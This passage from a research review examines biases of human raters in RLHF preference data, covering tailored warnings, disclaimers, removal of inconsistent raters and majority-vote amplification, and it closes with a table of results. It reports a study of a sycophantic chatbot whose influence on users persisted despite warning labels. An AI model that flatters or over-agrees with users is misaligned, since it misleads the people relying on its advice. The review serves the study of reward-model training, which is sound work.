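| Tailored | 100% | 89% | 81% |

These are large improvements, and the tailored warnings did no harm when the answer was sound. But a system can tailor a warning only if it can already identify, at least roughly, what is wrong with the answer. This makes a tailored warning closer to a short critique than to general advice, and it would be less useful for errors the system can't detect.

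General warnings have worked less well. Telling people that some statements might be false did not measurably change the effect of repetition. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered study in which 2,610 people used a chatbot that was too eager to agree with them. Some saw no label, while others saw one of three warnings. Labelling the system as AI had no effect. Labels that disclosed its sycophancy lowered people's trust in it and their opinion of its objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. They also didn't make people feel less understood by it.

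Raters could likewise learn to say they distrust confident answers while still preferring them. A developer who measured only what raters said would wrongly conclude that the warning had worked.

In a small study, *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short texts on finance, health and AI, with or without a disclaimer. Half the texts included persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend" and "don't wait". These phrases didn't raise trust (3.90 out of 5 with them, 3.97 without), so there was no increase in trust for the disclaimers to reduce.

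The study also shows why people's own reports are a poor measure of a warning's influence. When Todkar asked participants how much the disclaimer had influenced them, the average answer was 3.40 out of 5 for texts with a disclaimer in bold type and 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Developers can also leave the task as it is and discard ratings from people who seem unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public datasets for people who gave very different scores to nearly identical material. In PRISM, people had rated chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people had rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100.

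The typical rater in PRISM gave two similar items scores at least 15 points apart more than half the time. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Two requests in PluriHarms asked, in different technical language, how to raise a nuclear reactor's power while disabling its safety systems. One person rated the first 100 and the second 0. Across pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. This is evidence that wording alone can cause large changes in ratings, but the pairs weren't designed to differ in fluency or jargon, so it doesn't show which features of the wording were responsible.

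The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores averaging 13.2 points higher. Removing the inconsistent raters therefore raised the scores and, for 18.6% of requests, reversed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful.

That is a big change, but without an independent measure of harm, we can't tell whether the new verdicts are better or worse than the old ones. Severe raters might also be more consistent simply because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency could then select strict raters instead of careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering leads to better reward models.

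Filtering is even less likely to help with a bias that most raters share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that if working conditions such as stress push many raters' judgements in the same direction, checks based on agreement won't remove the bias. They haven't yet tested this hypothesis on raters, but the same statistical argument applies to a shared taste for jargon.

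Taking the majority verdict can amplify, in the labels, a preference that raters share. Suppose every rater has a 60% chance of picking the jargon version of two equally good answers. The jargon version gets 60% of the labels with one rater per pair, 65% with the majority of three independent raters, and 73% with the majority of nine. Dropping raters who often disagree with the majority could make this worse, because it would tend to remove those who dislike jargon.

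### Results by procedure

The table includes the psychology experiments that varied both wording and procedure, or wording and expertise, alongside the trials with model answers.

| Procedure | Study | Outcome measured | Effect of style tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate error questions | Hosking and colleagues | Errors reported | Yes, but only with this procedure | Confident tone still reduced reported errors |
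| Claim-by-claim comparison | *DxHF* | Agreement with existing labels | No | Rose from 61.6% to 66.3% |
| Wikipedia passages | Si and colleagues | Accuracy on claims | No | Rose from 59% to 73% |
| Search results and quotations | Jain and colleagues | Accuracy on difficult sentences | No | Rose from 69.3% to 73.3%, with no benefit after practice |
| Machine-written critiques | McAleese and colleagues | Serious problems accepted in "flawless" answers | No | 24%, against 6% in an unmatched check |
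| Subject expertise | Väth and colleagues | Satisfaction with explanations | Yes, without random assignment | Irrelevant neuroscience lost its appeal |
| More time | Si and colleagues | Accuracy on claims | No | Almost no correlation |
| Tailored warnings | *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* | Accuracy when much was invented | No | 81%, against 56% without a warning |
| Sycophancy labels | *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* | Opinions of the AI and its influence | No | Opinions fell slightly, with little change in influence |
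| Disclaimers | Todkar | Trust | Yes | Persuasive phrases had no effect to reduce |
| Removing inconsistent raters | Ghafouri and colleagues | Majority verdicts on harm | No | 18.6% reversed, accuracy unknown |
| Caution about poetic form | McGlone and Tofighbakhsh | Judged accuracy of aphorisms | Yes | Advantage of rhyme shrank |
| Follow-up question or self-explanation | Cruz and Lombrozo | Satisfaction with explanations | Yes | Effect of jargon roughly halved |
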